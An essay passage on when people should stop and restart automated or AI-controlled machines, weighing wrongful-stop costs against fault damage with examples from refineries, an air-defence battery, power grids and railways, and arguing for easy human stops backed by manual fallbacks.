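If a needless stop costs $10,000 and a faulty machine would do $990,000 of damage, stopping the machine is worthwhile even when the chance of a fault is only slightly above 1%, so people near it should be able to stop it without much evidence. After a 2012 refinery fire in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge order one.

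By the formula alone, a stopped machine should run again once *p* falls below the threshold used for stopping it. There is reason for a stricter standard, because whoever stops a machine in an emergency has to act on the evidence at hand, while engineers have time to investigate once it has stopped. If people can manage without the machine, another week of tests does little harm. The owner, who is losing money while it is idle, may also be too ready to believe that it is fixed.

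### When a wrongful stop kills

The threshold is much higher when people's lives depend on the machine. Suppose the battery at the power station is under attack. A needless stop would let through drones that kill 30 people, while a faulty battery would shoot down an aircraft with ten people aboard. The threshold is then 30 ÷ (30 + 10), or 75%, so an officer who sees an even chance that the battery is faulty should let it fire. On a quiet night a needless stop would do very little harm, so a slight doubt is enough to justify one. Someone who thinks it worse to kill ten passengers than to fail to protect 30 workers would give *H* more weight, which lowers the threshold.

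In Iraq in 2003, the Air Force came close to a wrongful stop when it banned Patriot crews from firing without permission, which left troops exposed to ballistic missiles.

On a power grid, there may be no time to reverse a wrongful stop. If an official has switched off the load-shedding relays and a 10% power shortfall makes the frequency fall by half a hertz per second, it drops from 50 hertz to 47.5 in five seconds. Many European generators may disconnect below that level. Nobody could switch the relays back on in time, let alone prove that they were safe. If they stay off for a week while an inspector looks for a fault, the network is exposed to such a collapse the whole time.

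It is usually better to make stopping such machines less harmful than to make them harder to stop. After the Lac-Mégantic disaster, for example, the Canadian regulator forbade railways to leave a locomotive attached to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods unattended on a main line. On a grid, simple relays could take over as soon as someone halts an AI controller. Perez would also require utilities, hospitals and banks to maintain a minimum service while their AI is stopped. A utility might need to keep and train staff who can run the network by hand, which is expensive if they rarely have to do it.

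The rules for restarting the battery could depend on the target. Any soldier who sees it aim at an airliner should be able to halt every launch. The duty officer could then immediately allow it to fire again at drones diving at the station, because delay is most dangerous and a mistake least likely with those targets. It should be allowed to fire at anything farther away only after engineers have found the fault.

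Headquarters also needs the power to order a stop, because reports from several bases may reveal a software fault that no single officer could detect. But it may not know that one of those bases is under attack. The base commander should therefore be able to keep the narrow permission in force for a few minutes, but should have to justify doing so afterwards. Here too, the evidence of an attack should come from something other than the battery's own radar.
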